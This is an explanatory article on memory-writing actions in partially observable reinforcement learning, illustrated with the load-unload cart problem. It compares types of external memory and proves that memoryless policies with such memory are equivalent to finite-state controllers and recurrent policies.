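# Memory-writing actions in partially observable reinforcement learning, and what they imply for myopia

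## Why does an agent that sees only part of its world need memory?

An agent needs memory because most environments show it only part of what matters. In reinforcement learning, a memory-writing action is an output that changes a store of information outside the agent's decision rule. The store's contents become part of the agent's input at the next step, so a memoryless rule, which looks only at the current input, can behave as though it remembered. Michael Littman described a hypothetical agent of this sort in 1993. Memory-writing actions also complicate claims that an agent is myopic, meaning that it disregards consequences beyond the current step, because the information it writes now is useful later.

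### The decision problem

A reinforcement-learning agent acts on an environment step by step and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The *state* $s_t$ is everything about the environment at step $t$ that affects what can happen next. The agent picks an *action* $a_t$, and the environment produces a new state and a *reward* $r_t$, which is a single number. If the agent can see the state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

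Often the agent cannot see the state. It receives an *observation* $o_t$, such as a camera image, whose probability depends on the state. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, helped to bring it into artificial intelligence. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, write a POMDP as

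$$\mathcal{P} = \langle S, O, A, R, p, \omega, \gamma, \mu \rangle .$$

Here $S$, $O$, $A$ and $R$ are the sets of possible states, observations, actions and rewards. The dynamics $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ give the probability of moving to state $s'$ with reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. $\omega(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the first state. An *episode* runs from the first state until the environment resets. The agent aims to maximize the expected value of the discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and with $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

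A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A memoryless, or reactive, policy $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ depends only on the current observation. A history-based policy can use the whole record $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Either kind is deterministic if the same input always leads to the same action, and stochastic otherwise. The *action value* $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Many learning methods estimate action values and then favour the actions with the highest estimates.

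An agent in a finite MDP doesn't need memory, because the current state already contains everything about the past that still matters. There is always a single deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal from every state. When the agent observes only part of the state, such a policy is not guaranteed to exist.

### A cart that cannot see its load

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) uses a small example called the load-unload problem. A cart runs on a track with an unloading place at the left end and a loading place at the right. It starts empty at the unloading end and must drive to the loading end, pick up a load, and drive back to get a reward. The cart can tell when it is at either end, but it cannot see whether it is loaded.

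A track with five locations has nine states: the cart can be empty at the start or at any of the three middle locations, at the loading end, or loaded at any of the middle locations or back home. The best route takes eight moves, four each way. At any middle location, an empty cart should go right and a loaded cart should go left, but the observation is the same. A deterministic memoryless policy must therefore choose the same move for both. If that move is left, the empty cart never gets past this location, and if it is right, the loaded cart never gets past it on the way home. Either way, the agent never receives a reward, however long the episode lasts. More training cannot help, because every deterministic memoryless policy has this defect.

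McCallum (1994), in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a case of perceptual aliasing, in which several states of the world give the agent the same sensation. Aliasing does harm only when states that look alike require different actions. If the cart had to go right whether loaded or empty, it would do just as well without a load sensor. Kaelbling (1996), in *State-Free Deterministic Policies*, gives the example of an agent heading to a printer in an office building. The agent may end up in either of two stretches of hall that look the same but require different moves. Under any deterministic memoryless policy, its average number of steps to the printer is infinite.

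Choosing directions at random lets the cart complete its round trip, but slowly. Suppose it leaves each end in the only sensible direction and, at every middle location, goes left or right with equal probability. It will wander until it reaches the loading end, then wander until it gets home. Crossing a distance of $d$ moves this way takes $d^2$ moves on average, so the round trip takes an average of $2d^2$ moves instead of the $2d$ needed by the direct route. On the five-location track, that is 32 moves instead of 8. With the ends fifty moves apart, it is 5,000 instead of 100. McCallum argued more generally that a stochastic policy degenerates into a random walk where many states are aliased, and that random choice may be too dangerous to use where a wrong move can do damage.

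### How much a memoryless policy can lose

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, quantify the loss with an even smaller POMDP. It has two states, two actions and a single observation, so the agent sees the same thing at every step. One action always leads to the first state and the other to the second. Changing state gives a reward of $R$, and staying in the same state gives $-R$. A deterministic memoryless policy has to repeat one action forever, so it receives $R$ at most once, on the first step, and $-R$ on every step after that.

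| Policy | Discounted return | With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and always changes it | $R/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 |
| Alternates the two actions (worst start) | $-R + \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats one action (best start) | $R - \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ | −8 |

Alternating is a history-based policy. The agent has to remember either its last action or whether the number of steps so far is odd or even, and either takes one bit of memory. The difference in return between the alternating policy and the coin-flip policy is roughly the value of that bit, and it grows without limit as $R$ grows. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite the result that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best history-based one. Since any loss can be enlarged by enlarging the rewards, the long-run reward per step is a more informative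 comparison. The alternating policy earns the highest reward the environment gives, the coin-flip policy earns the midpoint, and repeating one action earns the lowest.

Even the best memoryless policy is hard to find. In an MDP, a planner can improve the action for each state separately. Under partial observability, changing the action at one observation changes which hidden states the agent visits later, and therefore which actions are best at other observations. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) handles this by revising the policy for one time step and re-evaluating it before revising another. The method never makes the policy worse, but it can stop at a policy that no change at a single time step would improve, even if a better memoryless policy exists.

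Complexity results give reason to doubt that any fast method can always find a good memoryless policy. Deciding whether some deterministic memoryless policy meets a given target is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method that solves all of them. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) credits this result to Littman in 1994 and to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis in 1987. Vlassis and colleagues proved that finding the best stochastic policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as those problems, even for a "blind" policy, which receives no observations and picks actions with fixed probabilities.

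These are all worst-case results. Peshkin and colleagues remark that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a large benchmark by Cohen and Parmentier (2023) in which a planning method for memoryless policies came within 20% of the optimal value on 60% of the problems. So a designer cannot tell from partial observability alone that an agent needs memory. The cart needs it because the correct moves in its aliased states are opposite.

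### The usual remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the policy a window containing the last $k$ observations and the actions between them. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) analyses policies of this kind. For the cart, $k = 2$ is enough, because at a middle location it can repeat its previous move. A window fails when the relevant event happened before it begins, and lengthening the window rapidly increases the number of possible contents. With three possible observations and two actions, there are 18 possible contents for a window of two steps and about 30 million for a window of ten, each of which may need its own action. McCallum adds that most tasks need different amounts of memory at different steps, which a fixed-length window cannot provide. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also work on a window of past inputs,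 but they learn what to use from it and so don't need a separate entry for each possible content.

A *belief state* replaces the record of the past with a probability for each state, $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. After action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\omega(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} \omega(o_{t+1} \mid s'') \sum_{s} p(s'' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)} .$$

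The inner sum applies the dynamics to the old belief, where $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of the new state whatever the reward. The factor $\omega$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the cart is somewhere in the middle, equally likely to be loaded or empty, and now has a scale that reads "heavy" 80% of the time when it is loaded and 20% of the time when it is empty. One "heavy" reading raises the probability of a load from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94.

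Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) recall in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that the belief is a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions, meaning that a policy that receives only $b_t$ can do as well as one that receives the entire history. But to compute the belief, the agent must know $p$ and $\omega$ and keep a probability for every state. Planning is even harder, because the complexity of the optimal value function over beliefs grows exponentially with the length of the episode, according to van Zuijlen and Antunes.

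When nobody can write down $p$ and $\omega$, the common choice is a *recurrent policy*. It keeps a hidden state $z_t$, a vector of numbers inside the policy, which it updates at every step and acts on:

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_t).$$

The update $f$ is usually a recurrent neural network such as an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose gates control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each step. Training normally adjusts $f$ and $\pi$ together, without anyone specifying what the numbers in $z_t$ should represent. These numbers can encode a belief. Zhao and colleagues proved that when each action only permutes the states, a linear update with one number per state can reproduce the logarithm of the belief, up to normalisation.

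A recurrent network can retain the past without having learned what to retain, provided that the layers reading $z_t$ learn to pick out what matters. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent units at their random initial values and trained only the rest of the agent. These frozen networks supported recall over hundreds of steps and matched trained ones on most tasks, with 47 to 70% fewer trainable parameters. The finding has limits, since Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which frozen networks failed at counting.

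### Memory outside the agent

Peshkin and colleagues put the memory in the agent's surroundings, whereas windows, beliefs and hidden states are all part of the agent. People do the same when they write a shopping list, or leave a book by the door so that they will take it to work. They change what they will perceive later, and then need only react to it. A single bit that the cart could set and read would help it in the same way, and one bit is enough for its problem. The rule choosing the cart's moves would still be memoryless, since it would use only the current input. Yet the cart would now turn left or right according to something that happened several steps earlier, which no memoryless policy could do without the bit. This raises the question of whether the agent is still memoryless.

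## How can writing to memory be made an action?

A designer can make writing an action by adding a memory to the environment, showing its contents to the agent with every observation, and giving every action a second part that changes the memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues define this setup in a way that covers both the cart's single bit and memories that restrict what the agent can write.

### One time step

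An *external memory* has four parts, which Toro Icarte and colleagues label $M$, $W$, $\Gamma$ and $\eta$. $M$ is the finite set of possible memory contents, and $W$ is a finite set of write actions. The update rule $\Gamma(m' \mid m, w, o, a, r, o')$ gives the probability that the contents change from $m$ to $m'$, and $\eta$ is the distribution of the contents at the start of an episode. The update rule has so many inputs because some memories copy observations or actions into the store. The cart's memory is a single bit, with $M = \{0,1\}$ and $W = \{0,1\}$, and its update needs only the input $w$. The bit takes whatever value the agent writes, so $\Gamma$ equals 1 when $m' = w$ and 0 otherwise.

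The original POMDP and the memory together make up the *memory-augmented environment*. An episode starts with a state $s_0$ drawn from $\mu$, an observation $o_0$ drawn from $\omega(\cdot \mid s_0)$ and contents $m_0$ drawn from $\eta$. Step $t$ then runs as follows:

1. The agent receives the pair $\langle o_t, m_t \rangle$.
2. It chooses a world action and a write action together, $\langle a_t, w_t \rangle$. A memoryless policy for this environment has the form $\pi(a_t, w_t \mid o_t, m_t)$.
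3. The original environment produces the reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, and then the next observation $o_{t+1}$ with probability $\omega(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$.
4. The contents become $m_{t+1}$ with probability $\Gamma(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, w_t, o_t, a_t, r_t, o_{t+1})$.
5. The agent receives $r_t$ and the new pair $\langle o_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \rangle$.

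The agent chooses $w_t$ before it knows $r_t$ or $o_{t+1}$. It has to wait a step to record anything about the new observation, unless the designer has picked a $\Gamma$ that copies $o_{t+1}$ automatically.

Neither $m_t$ nor $w_t$ appears in $p$. A write therefore has no effect on the reward of the same step or on the next state of the world. It can increase reward only later, if the agent reads the contents and picks a different world action because of them.

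The learning algorithm treats the memory's contents as extra input and the writes as extra output, so any standard method for memoryless policies can run unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed fewer than 40 lines of code to add each of their memories to OpenAI Gym, a widely used toolkit of reinforcement-learning environments. Adding a memory also never makes the best memoryless policy worse, because the agent can ignore the contents.

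### The enlarged decision problem

The memory-augmented environment is itself a POMDP, $\mathcal{P}' = \langle S', O', A', R', p', \omega', \gamma', \mu' \rangle$. The rewards and the discount factor stay the same. The sets of states, observations and actions become

$$S' = S \times M \times O, \qquad O' = M \times O, \qquad A' = A \times W ,$$

and the dynamics and the distribution of the first state become

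$$p'(\langle s', m', o' \rangle, r \mid \langle s, m, o \rangle, \langle a, w \rangle) = p(s', r \mid s, a)\; \omega(o' \mid s')\; \Gamma(m' \mid m, w, o, a, r, o'),$$

$$\mu'(\langle s, m, o \rangle) = \mu(s)\, \eta(m)\, \omega(o \mid s).$$

The product in $p'$ combines steps 3 and 4 of the list above. Under the new observation rule $\omega'$, which is deterministic, the agent always sees the $m$ and $o$ parts of the new state exactly. It never sees $s$, so the problem is still partially observable.

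The state includes the observation $o$ because a state has to contain everything that affects what happens next, and $\Gamma$ can depend on the observation that the agent has just received. Suppose a loaded cart has the scale from the previous section, which reads "heavy" 80% of the time, and a memory that stores the reading. If the state were only $\langle s, m \rangle$, it would not include what the scale had read. The memory update would have to draw a second reading, which would differ from the one the agent saw 32% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8$). With $o$ in the state, the memory stores the reading that the agent saw.

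This precaution is unnecessary when the memory depends only on what the agent writes. *My Brain is Full* (2013) uses the smaller state space $S \times M$ for policies that move freely among $k$ memory states.

### One bit for the cart

Peshkin and colleagues solve the load-unload problem with a bit that is 1 while the cart should go right and 0 while it should go left. Four rules are enough:

- at the unloading end, go right and write 1;
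- at the loading end, go left and write 0;
- at a middle location with the bit at 1, go right and write 1;
- at a middle location with the bit at 0, go left and write 0.

On the track with five locations, numbered from the unloading end, an episode that starts with the bit at 0 runs like this:

| Step | Hidden state | Observation | Bit | World action | Write action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | location 1, empty | unloading end | 0 | right | 1 |
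| 1 | location 2, empty | middle | 1 | right | 1 |
| 2 | location 3, empty | middle | 1 | right | 1 |
| 3 | location 4, empty | middle | 1 | right | 1 |
| 4 | location 5, loading | loading end | 1 | left | 0 |
| 5 | location 4, loaded | middle | 0 | left | 0 |
| 6 | location 3, loaded | middle | 0 | left | 0 |
| 7 | location 2, loaded | middle | 0 | left | 0 |

The cart takes the shortest route, and its eighth move brings it home and earns the reward. At steps 3 and 5 it is in the same place with the same observation, but it makes opposite moves because the bit differs.

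Six of the eight writes repeat the bit's current value. The bit always takes the value written, so the agent must rewrite the value at every step to keep it, and one wrong write loses the information. The damage is small here because the cart corrects the bit at the next end it reaches. If the cart wrongly writes 0 at step 2, it turns round at location 4, drives back to the unloading end, sets the bit to 1 and starts again. The episode then takes 14 moves instead of 8.

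### Writing in parallel or as a separate step

In the trace, the cart writes and moves at the same time. Peshkin and colleagues also describe a design in which changing a bit is a separate action that takes a step, during which the cart doesn't move. The agent then picks one action from $A \cup W$, the world actions and write actions combined, instead of picking one of each.

With $L$ bits, separate writing adds $L$ actions, each of which changes one bit. (It adds $2L$ if setting and clearing a bit are separate actions, as they were in the experiments of Peshkin and colleagues.) Parallel writing multiplies the number of actions by $2^L$, because the agent can combine each world action with any new contents. For a cart with two moves, the numbers are:

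| Bits | Actions, separate writing | Actions, parallel writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 12 | 2,048 |

Both designs multiply the number of possible inputs by $2^L$. With ten bits and three observations there are 3,072 inputs, so a table with one value for each input-action pair would have about 37,000 entries with separate writing and 6.3 million with parallel writing. Peshkin and colleagues usually prefer separate writing for this reason.

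Its drawback is the lost time. If the bit starts at 1, the cart needs a single write, at the loading end, and the episode takes nine steps instead of eight. Nine is also the optimal trial length that Peshkin and colleagues report. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra step cuts the discounted value of a reward of 1 from about 0.48 to 0.43, which biases the agent against using its memory. Peshkin and colleagues point out that most algorithms can correct for this by not discounting write steps, which restores the value to 0.48. This fully corrects the problem for the cart, since nothing else happens while it stands still. In an environment that changes by itself, such as a video game, the agent still loses the time, whatever the discount factor is.

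The two designs can also be combined. Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, built a memory that Stewart Wilson had proposed the year before. The agent writes and moves in parallel, but one of its nine world actions is to do nothing, so it can spend several steps only writing when that is worth the delay. For each bit, it can write 0, 1 or a "#" that leaves the bit unchanged, so it doesn't have to keep repeating a value as the cart does.

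### What different memories let the agent write

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare four kinds of memory, and in all of them writing is parallel. *Bk* is the free memory used so far, with $k$ bits that the agent can set to any values. The other three are buffers with $k$ slots, all empty at first. Pushing a new entry into the buffer removes the oldest one:

$$\langle e^1, e^2, \ldots, e^k \rangle \;\rightarrow\; \langle e^2, \ldots, e^k, e_{\text{new}} \rangle .$$

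*Kk* is a fixed window. Its only "write action" is to push the observation on which the agent has just acted, and this happens at every step. *Ok* also stores observations, but the agent chooses at each step whether to push ($\top$) or leave the buffer unchanged ($\bot$). *OAk* offers the same choice, but each entry pairs the observation with the world action taken in response.

| Memory | Contents | Write actions | Smallest version that solves the five-location cart problem |
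|---|---|---|---|
| Bk | any $k$ bits | $2^k$ | B1 |
| Kk | the last $k$ observations before the current one | 1 | K3 |
| Ok | $k$ observations that the agent chose to store | 2 | O1 |
| OAk | $k$ observation–action pairs that the agent chose to store | 2 | OA1 |

Bk lets the agent write anything that fits into $k$ bits, including falsehoods. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this with the *gravity domain*, a grid where an agent has to reach a cookie. A force pulls the agent down, so that 90% of its attempts to move up take it down instead. Pressing a button switches the force off. The agent cannot see whether the force is on, but one bit is enough to keep track of it. However, the agent can write "off" without having pressed the button, and it will then head straight for the cookie and struggle against the force.

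With Kk, the agent can neither record something false nor choose what to keep. On the five-location track, the cart must look back as far as the last end it visited. This takes three slots, because two could both hold "middle", which looks the same in both directions. If the ends were fifty moves apart, it would need 49 slots. The two-step window in the previous section was enough because it included the cart's own moves, which Kk leaves out. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) tested several memories on a version of load-unload and found that a fixed window could not compete with the others.

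An Ok buffer with one slot is enough for a track of any length. The cart pushes its observation into the buffer at each end and never in between, so the slot always shows which end the cart visited last. The slot cannot hold "loading end" before the cart has been there. There are only two write actions however large $k$ is, so the buffer doubles the action set for every $k$.

Ok cannot store the agent's own actions, which some problems require. In the two-state example of Singh and colleagues, the observation is always the same and the agent should alternate between its two actions. It can fill an Ok buffer with copies of that observation, but after $k$ pushes the contents can no longer change, so a deterministic policy repeats a single action from then on. With OA1, the agent stores its last action and does the other one. OAk still cannot store anything the agent might work out for itself,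 such as a running count or an estimate of how likely it is that the cart is loaded. The agent can store only the raw events and work out such quantities again from them. The next section discusses how much memory of each kind is enough for an optimal policy.

These restrictions apply to direct writing, but an agent can sometimes get around them through its world actions. Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021), in *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning in a Simple POMDP*, studied an agent that repeatedly plays one of two slot-machine arms, A or B. Each play pays $+1$ or $-1$, and one arm pays $+1$ more often, but the agent doesn't know which. Its memory is a fixed window of its last $m$ plays and their rewards. An agent that plays only $m$ times in total picks the worse arm with a probability of about $(\ln m)/m$ at best, and one might expect an agent that remembers only its last $m$ plays to do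 no better.

Geiger and colleagues found policies that do far better over long runs. Most of the time, the agent repeats the play it made $m$ steps ago, so the pattern of As and Bs in the window cycles unchanged. The agent may change one letter only when all $m$ rewards favour the same arm, and this moves it to a neighbouring pattern in a chain that runs from all As to all Bs. Its place in the chain then reflects evidence that left the window long ago. With $m = 7$ the chain has 20 patterns, and the probability of playing the worse arm becomes exponentially small in $2^m$. For prime $m$, the length of the chain is based on a conjecture that mathematicians have checked up to $m = 37$. The drawback of writing to memory this way is that the agent has to keep playing both arms while the pattern contains both letters.

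### Early history and stigmergy

The idea is older than its formal definition. Peshkin and colleagues trace it to classifier systems, learning programs developed by John Holland and others that are made up of a population of if-then rules. Some versions keep a list of internal messages that rules can match alongside the input from the environment, so a message posted at one step can influence the action at the next. Wilson's 1994 system, ZCS, dropped this list for simplicity, but he proposed adding memory back in a much simpler form, as a register of bits. Cliff and Ross tested registers of one and two bits. With one bit, their program learned to move almost optimally in a small maze with two cells that look alike but require opposite moves.

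Littman's 1993 agent with a binary memory was hypothetical. According to Peshkin and colleagues, his later work on the idea assumed a complete model of the environment and searched for policies by branch and bound, which discards groups of policies that provably cannot beat the best found so far. The algorithms in Mario Martín's 1998 doctoral thesis needed no model and found good policies for simulated visual search and block stacking. However, they assumed that some deterministic policy reaches the goal within a set number of steps from every starting point, and they did not look for short routes.

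Toro Icarte and colleagues credit Peshkin and colleagues with the first experiments to combine a binary memory with tabular reinforcement learning, which stores a separate value for each input and action. The credit holds only for tabular learning, since Cliff and Ross had published experiments with a rule-based learner four years earlier.

Peshkin and colleagues called their approach *stigmergic*. Stigmergy originally described insect behaviour in which the results of earlier activity prompt further activity, and roboticists use the term for any agent whose changes to the world guide what it does later. *Societal Implicit Memory and his Speed on Tracking Extrema over Dynamic Environments* describes ants as using their environment as an external memory. An ant's changes to its surroundings and the slot-machine agent's plays are part of the world, so they can have effects besides informing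 the agent, whereas the bits of an external memory only appear in the agent's input.

The sources disagree about whether the memory bits belong to the agent or the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the memory as part of the environment. Peshkin and colleagues place the bits outside the learner but call the learner and the bits together "the entire agent". Cliff and Ross describe Wilson's register as internal to the system and consider "internal state" a more neutral term than "memory".

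## Is a memoryless policy with external memory equivalent to a policy with internal state?

The two are equivalent in behaviour. Every memoryless policy with external memory has a counterpart with internal state that gives each action the same probability after the same history, so counting the memory as part of the agent or the environment makes no difference to behaviour. The reverse also holds if the external memory is large enough and keeps what the agent writes, and if the agent can base its write on the world action it has just drawn.

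### From external memory to a controller

A *finite-state controller* is a policy with a finite set $N$ of internal nodes. In the general version that *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses, the controller draws its action $a$ and next node $n'$ jointly from a distribution $\kappa(a, n' \mid n, o)$, where $n$ is its current node and $o$ is the observation.

Compare this with a memoryless policy $\pi(a, w \mid o, m)$ for a memory that takes whatever value the agent writes. If each possible memory content is read as a node, the two are the same table of numbers:

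$$\kappa(a, n' \mid n, o) = \pi(a, n' \mid o, n).$$

To prove that they behave alike, let $\alpha_t(m)$ be the probability that the memory contains $m$ after the history $h_t$. At the start, $\alpha_0 = \eta$. The probability of the next action is then

$$P(a \mid h_t) = \sum_m \alpha_t(m) \sum_w \pi(a, w \mid o_t, m),$$

and once the agent has taken $a_t$, the probabilities of the new contents are

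$$\alpha_{t+1}(m') = \frac{\sum_m \alpha_t(m)\, \pi(a_t, m' \mid o_t, m)}{P(a_t \mid h_t)} .$$

The next observation depends only on the world, and the contents hold no information about the hidden state beyond the history, so the observation does not change $\alpha_{t+1}$. A controller that draws its first node from $\eta$ satisfies the same two equations, with "node" in place of "contents". By induction on $t$, both policies give every action the same probability after every history. The environment responds to both in the same way, so every sequence of states, observations, actions and rewards has the same probability under both, and the expected return is the same for every discount factor.

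If the memory has a more complicated update rule, the controller's node update must include it:

$$\kappa(a, n' \mid n, o) = \sum_w \pi(a, w \mid o, n)\, \Gamma(n' \mid n, w, o, a).$$

This covers Ok and OAk. A memory that also copied the reward or the next observation would need a controller that receives them too.

In *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) prove a two-way version of this result. They make $k$ copies of every state of a POMDP, one for each possible memory content, and let each action also pick the next copy. Memoryless policies on the copied POMDP produce the same set of Markov chains as $k$-node controllers on the original POMDP.

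### Controllers with one action per node

*Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (Hansen, 2013; first presented in 1998) uses a narrower kind of controller, in which each node has one fixed action and the next observation determines the next node. The cart needs two nodes, one for going right and one for going left, and it switches between them at the ends of the track.

*My Brain is Full* describes this as a restriction, since free memory does not tie each memory content to one action. The restriction can require extra nodes, but it rules out no behaviour. We can make a node for every pair $(a, w)$, which means "take action $a$, having written $w$". When the next observation $o'$ arrives, we draw the next pair from $\pi(\cdot \mid o', w)$. This reproduces the original policy with at most $|A| \times |M|$ nodes, provided that the transitions between nodes can be random whenever the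 policy is.

*Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013) describes external-memory policies as finite-state controllers with special constraints on their structure. This is right for a fixed window, where the agent cannot choose the next node, and for separate writing, where each step can either change the node or act on the world, but not both. If the agent can write anything to memory in the same step as it acts on the world, the only constraint left is that $k$ bits give $2^k$ nodes, and a policy can leave some unused.

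The translation is also useful in practice. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013) treats each pair of controller node and world state as a single state. Under a fixed controller, these pairs form a Markov chain, so solving linear equations gives the policy's exact value. The five-location cart has nine states and two memory contents, so there are 18 equations, and their solution gives the 0.48 found earlier for $\gamma = 0.9$. Finding the best deterministic controller of a given size amounts to finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for the combined problem, in which the agent sees the node but not the world state. The search for the best controller is therefore NP-hard, like the search for the best memoryless policy.

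### From a recurrent policy to a memoryless one

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give a definition of internal state that covers windows, controllers and beliefs. The agent updates its state from the previous state, its last action and the new observation, and then acts on the result:

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_t).$$

A recurrent policy has this form, though some recurrent policies ignore the last action. To make it memoryless, let the external memory hold one hidden state and one action. Each step then runs as follows:

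1. The agent receives $o_t$ and the contents $m_t = (z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. It computes $z_t = f(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$.
3. It draws the world action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid z_t)$.
4. It writes $w_t = (z_t, a_t)$.

The four steps use only the current input, so the new policy is memoryless. At the first step the memory is empty, so the agent computes $z_0$ from $o_0$ alone. If the memory holds the right pair at step $t$, the agent computes the same $z_t$ as the recurrent policy, draws $a_t$ with the same probabilities and leaves the right pair for step $t+1$. By induction, the two policies agree after every history.

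The agent writes to memory before it sees the next observation, so it cannot compute $z_{t+1}$ yet and has to store its last action for that computation. For controllers that wait for the next observation before updating their memory, Junges and colleagues instead insert an extra state after every action to give the memory time to update. Storing the action avoids this extra step but multiplies the number of possible memory contents by $|A|$.

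Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States*, make the same translation for neural networks. They split a recurrent network into one function that produces the action and another that produces the next hidden state. In their memory version, a single non-recurrent policy computes both functions and outputs the next hidden state as a memory write. The two versions do the same calculations and differ only in whether the hidden state counts as part of the policy or part of the environment's state. The memoryless policy must be able to compute both functions, which a table with an entry for every input can always do but a small network may not be able to.

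### The memory must keep what the agent writes

A recurrent policy's hidden state reaches the next step unchanged. To be equivalent, an external memory has to be just as reliable, and it has to reset whenever the hidden state would. Suppose a bit in external memory flips with a probability of 1% at each step, and the agent keeps rewriting the value it reads. After 100 steps, the bit is correct with a probability of only 57%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

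Zhang and colleagues add noise with a variance of $10^{-6}$ to their memory because their training method needs it. Each stored number therefore moves by about 0.001 per step. If the policy tries to hold a number constant for 100 steps, the errors accumulate to about 0.01, which is harmless unless the policy depends on very fine distinctions. Strictly speaking, the noisy version is equivalent to a recurrent network with random updates, not to the original deterministic one.

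### The write must be able to depend on the world action

In step 4 above, the agent writes down the action it drew in step 3. It cannot do this if the policy chooses its two outputs independently, as $\pi(a \mid o, m)\,\pi(w \mid o, m)$, because $w$ then cannot depend on which $a$ was drawn.

The two-state problem of Singh and colleagues shows the effect. The observation never changes, and the agent earns 1 whenever it changes the state and loses 1 whenever it doesn't. Take a policy that tosses a coin for its first action, A or B, and alternates from then on. It needs to remember what it did first. The probabilities after the first step are:

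| First action | Memory afterwards | Joint choice | Independent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A | B | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | A | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | B | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the agent chooses its action and memory write jointly, it always takes the opposite of its first action at the second step, but if it chooses them independently, it does so only half the time. Its later actions are no longer random, so it can record them correctly and alternate from then on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing independently lowers the expected return from 9 to 8.1. Adding more bits doesn't help if the memory starts out the same in every episode and receives nothing but the write, because its contents after the first step are still independent of the first action.

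This problem doesn't arise for deterministic policies such as the cart's, because the input determines the action. But an agent that is still learning usually draws its actions at random to explore, so the condition matters in training even if the final policy is deterministic.

A designer can meet the condition by using one distribution over all combinations of world action and write, or by drawing the world action first and choosing the write based on it. OAk memory instead copies the action the agent took, so the stored entry is correct even if the agent chooses whether to push independently of its action. The agent can also let a random number, drawn one step earlier and held in memory, determine its action, and then use the same number to choose the write. This takes extra storage, and with finitely many random numbers it reproduces some probabilities only approximately.

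Junges and colleagues found the same obstacle in controllers whose node update ignores the action taken, which some earlier papers use. Their translation into a memoryless policy fails for these controllers because a memoryless policy that chooses freely among pairs of action and node can do things they cannot.

### How much storage is enough?

To copy a particular policy, the memory needs as many possible contents as the policy has internal states, plus room for the last action where it matters. A designer who doesn't know the best policy in advance needs a guarantee based on the problem itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a memory *sufficiently expressive* if there is a rule $f(m, o, a)$ for choosing writes under which two histories that end in the same observation but lead to different belief states can never leave the same contents in memory. The current observation and the memory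 contents then identify the belief. Since an optimal policy needs only the belief, the best memoryless policy with this memory does as well as the best history-based policy.

They also prove how many bits of free memory are enough. Let $u$ stand for the largest number of different beliefs that the agent can hold at any one observation. The memory is then sufficiently expressive if its number of bits is at least

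$$\lceil \log_2 |O| \rceil + \lceil \log_2 u \rceil + \lceil \log_2 |A| \rceil .$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The three terms are the numbers of bits needed to write down the current observation, belief and action. At the next step, the agent applies Bayes' rule to the stored values and the new observation to get the new belief.

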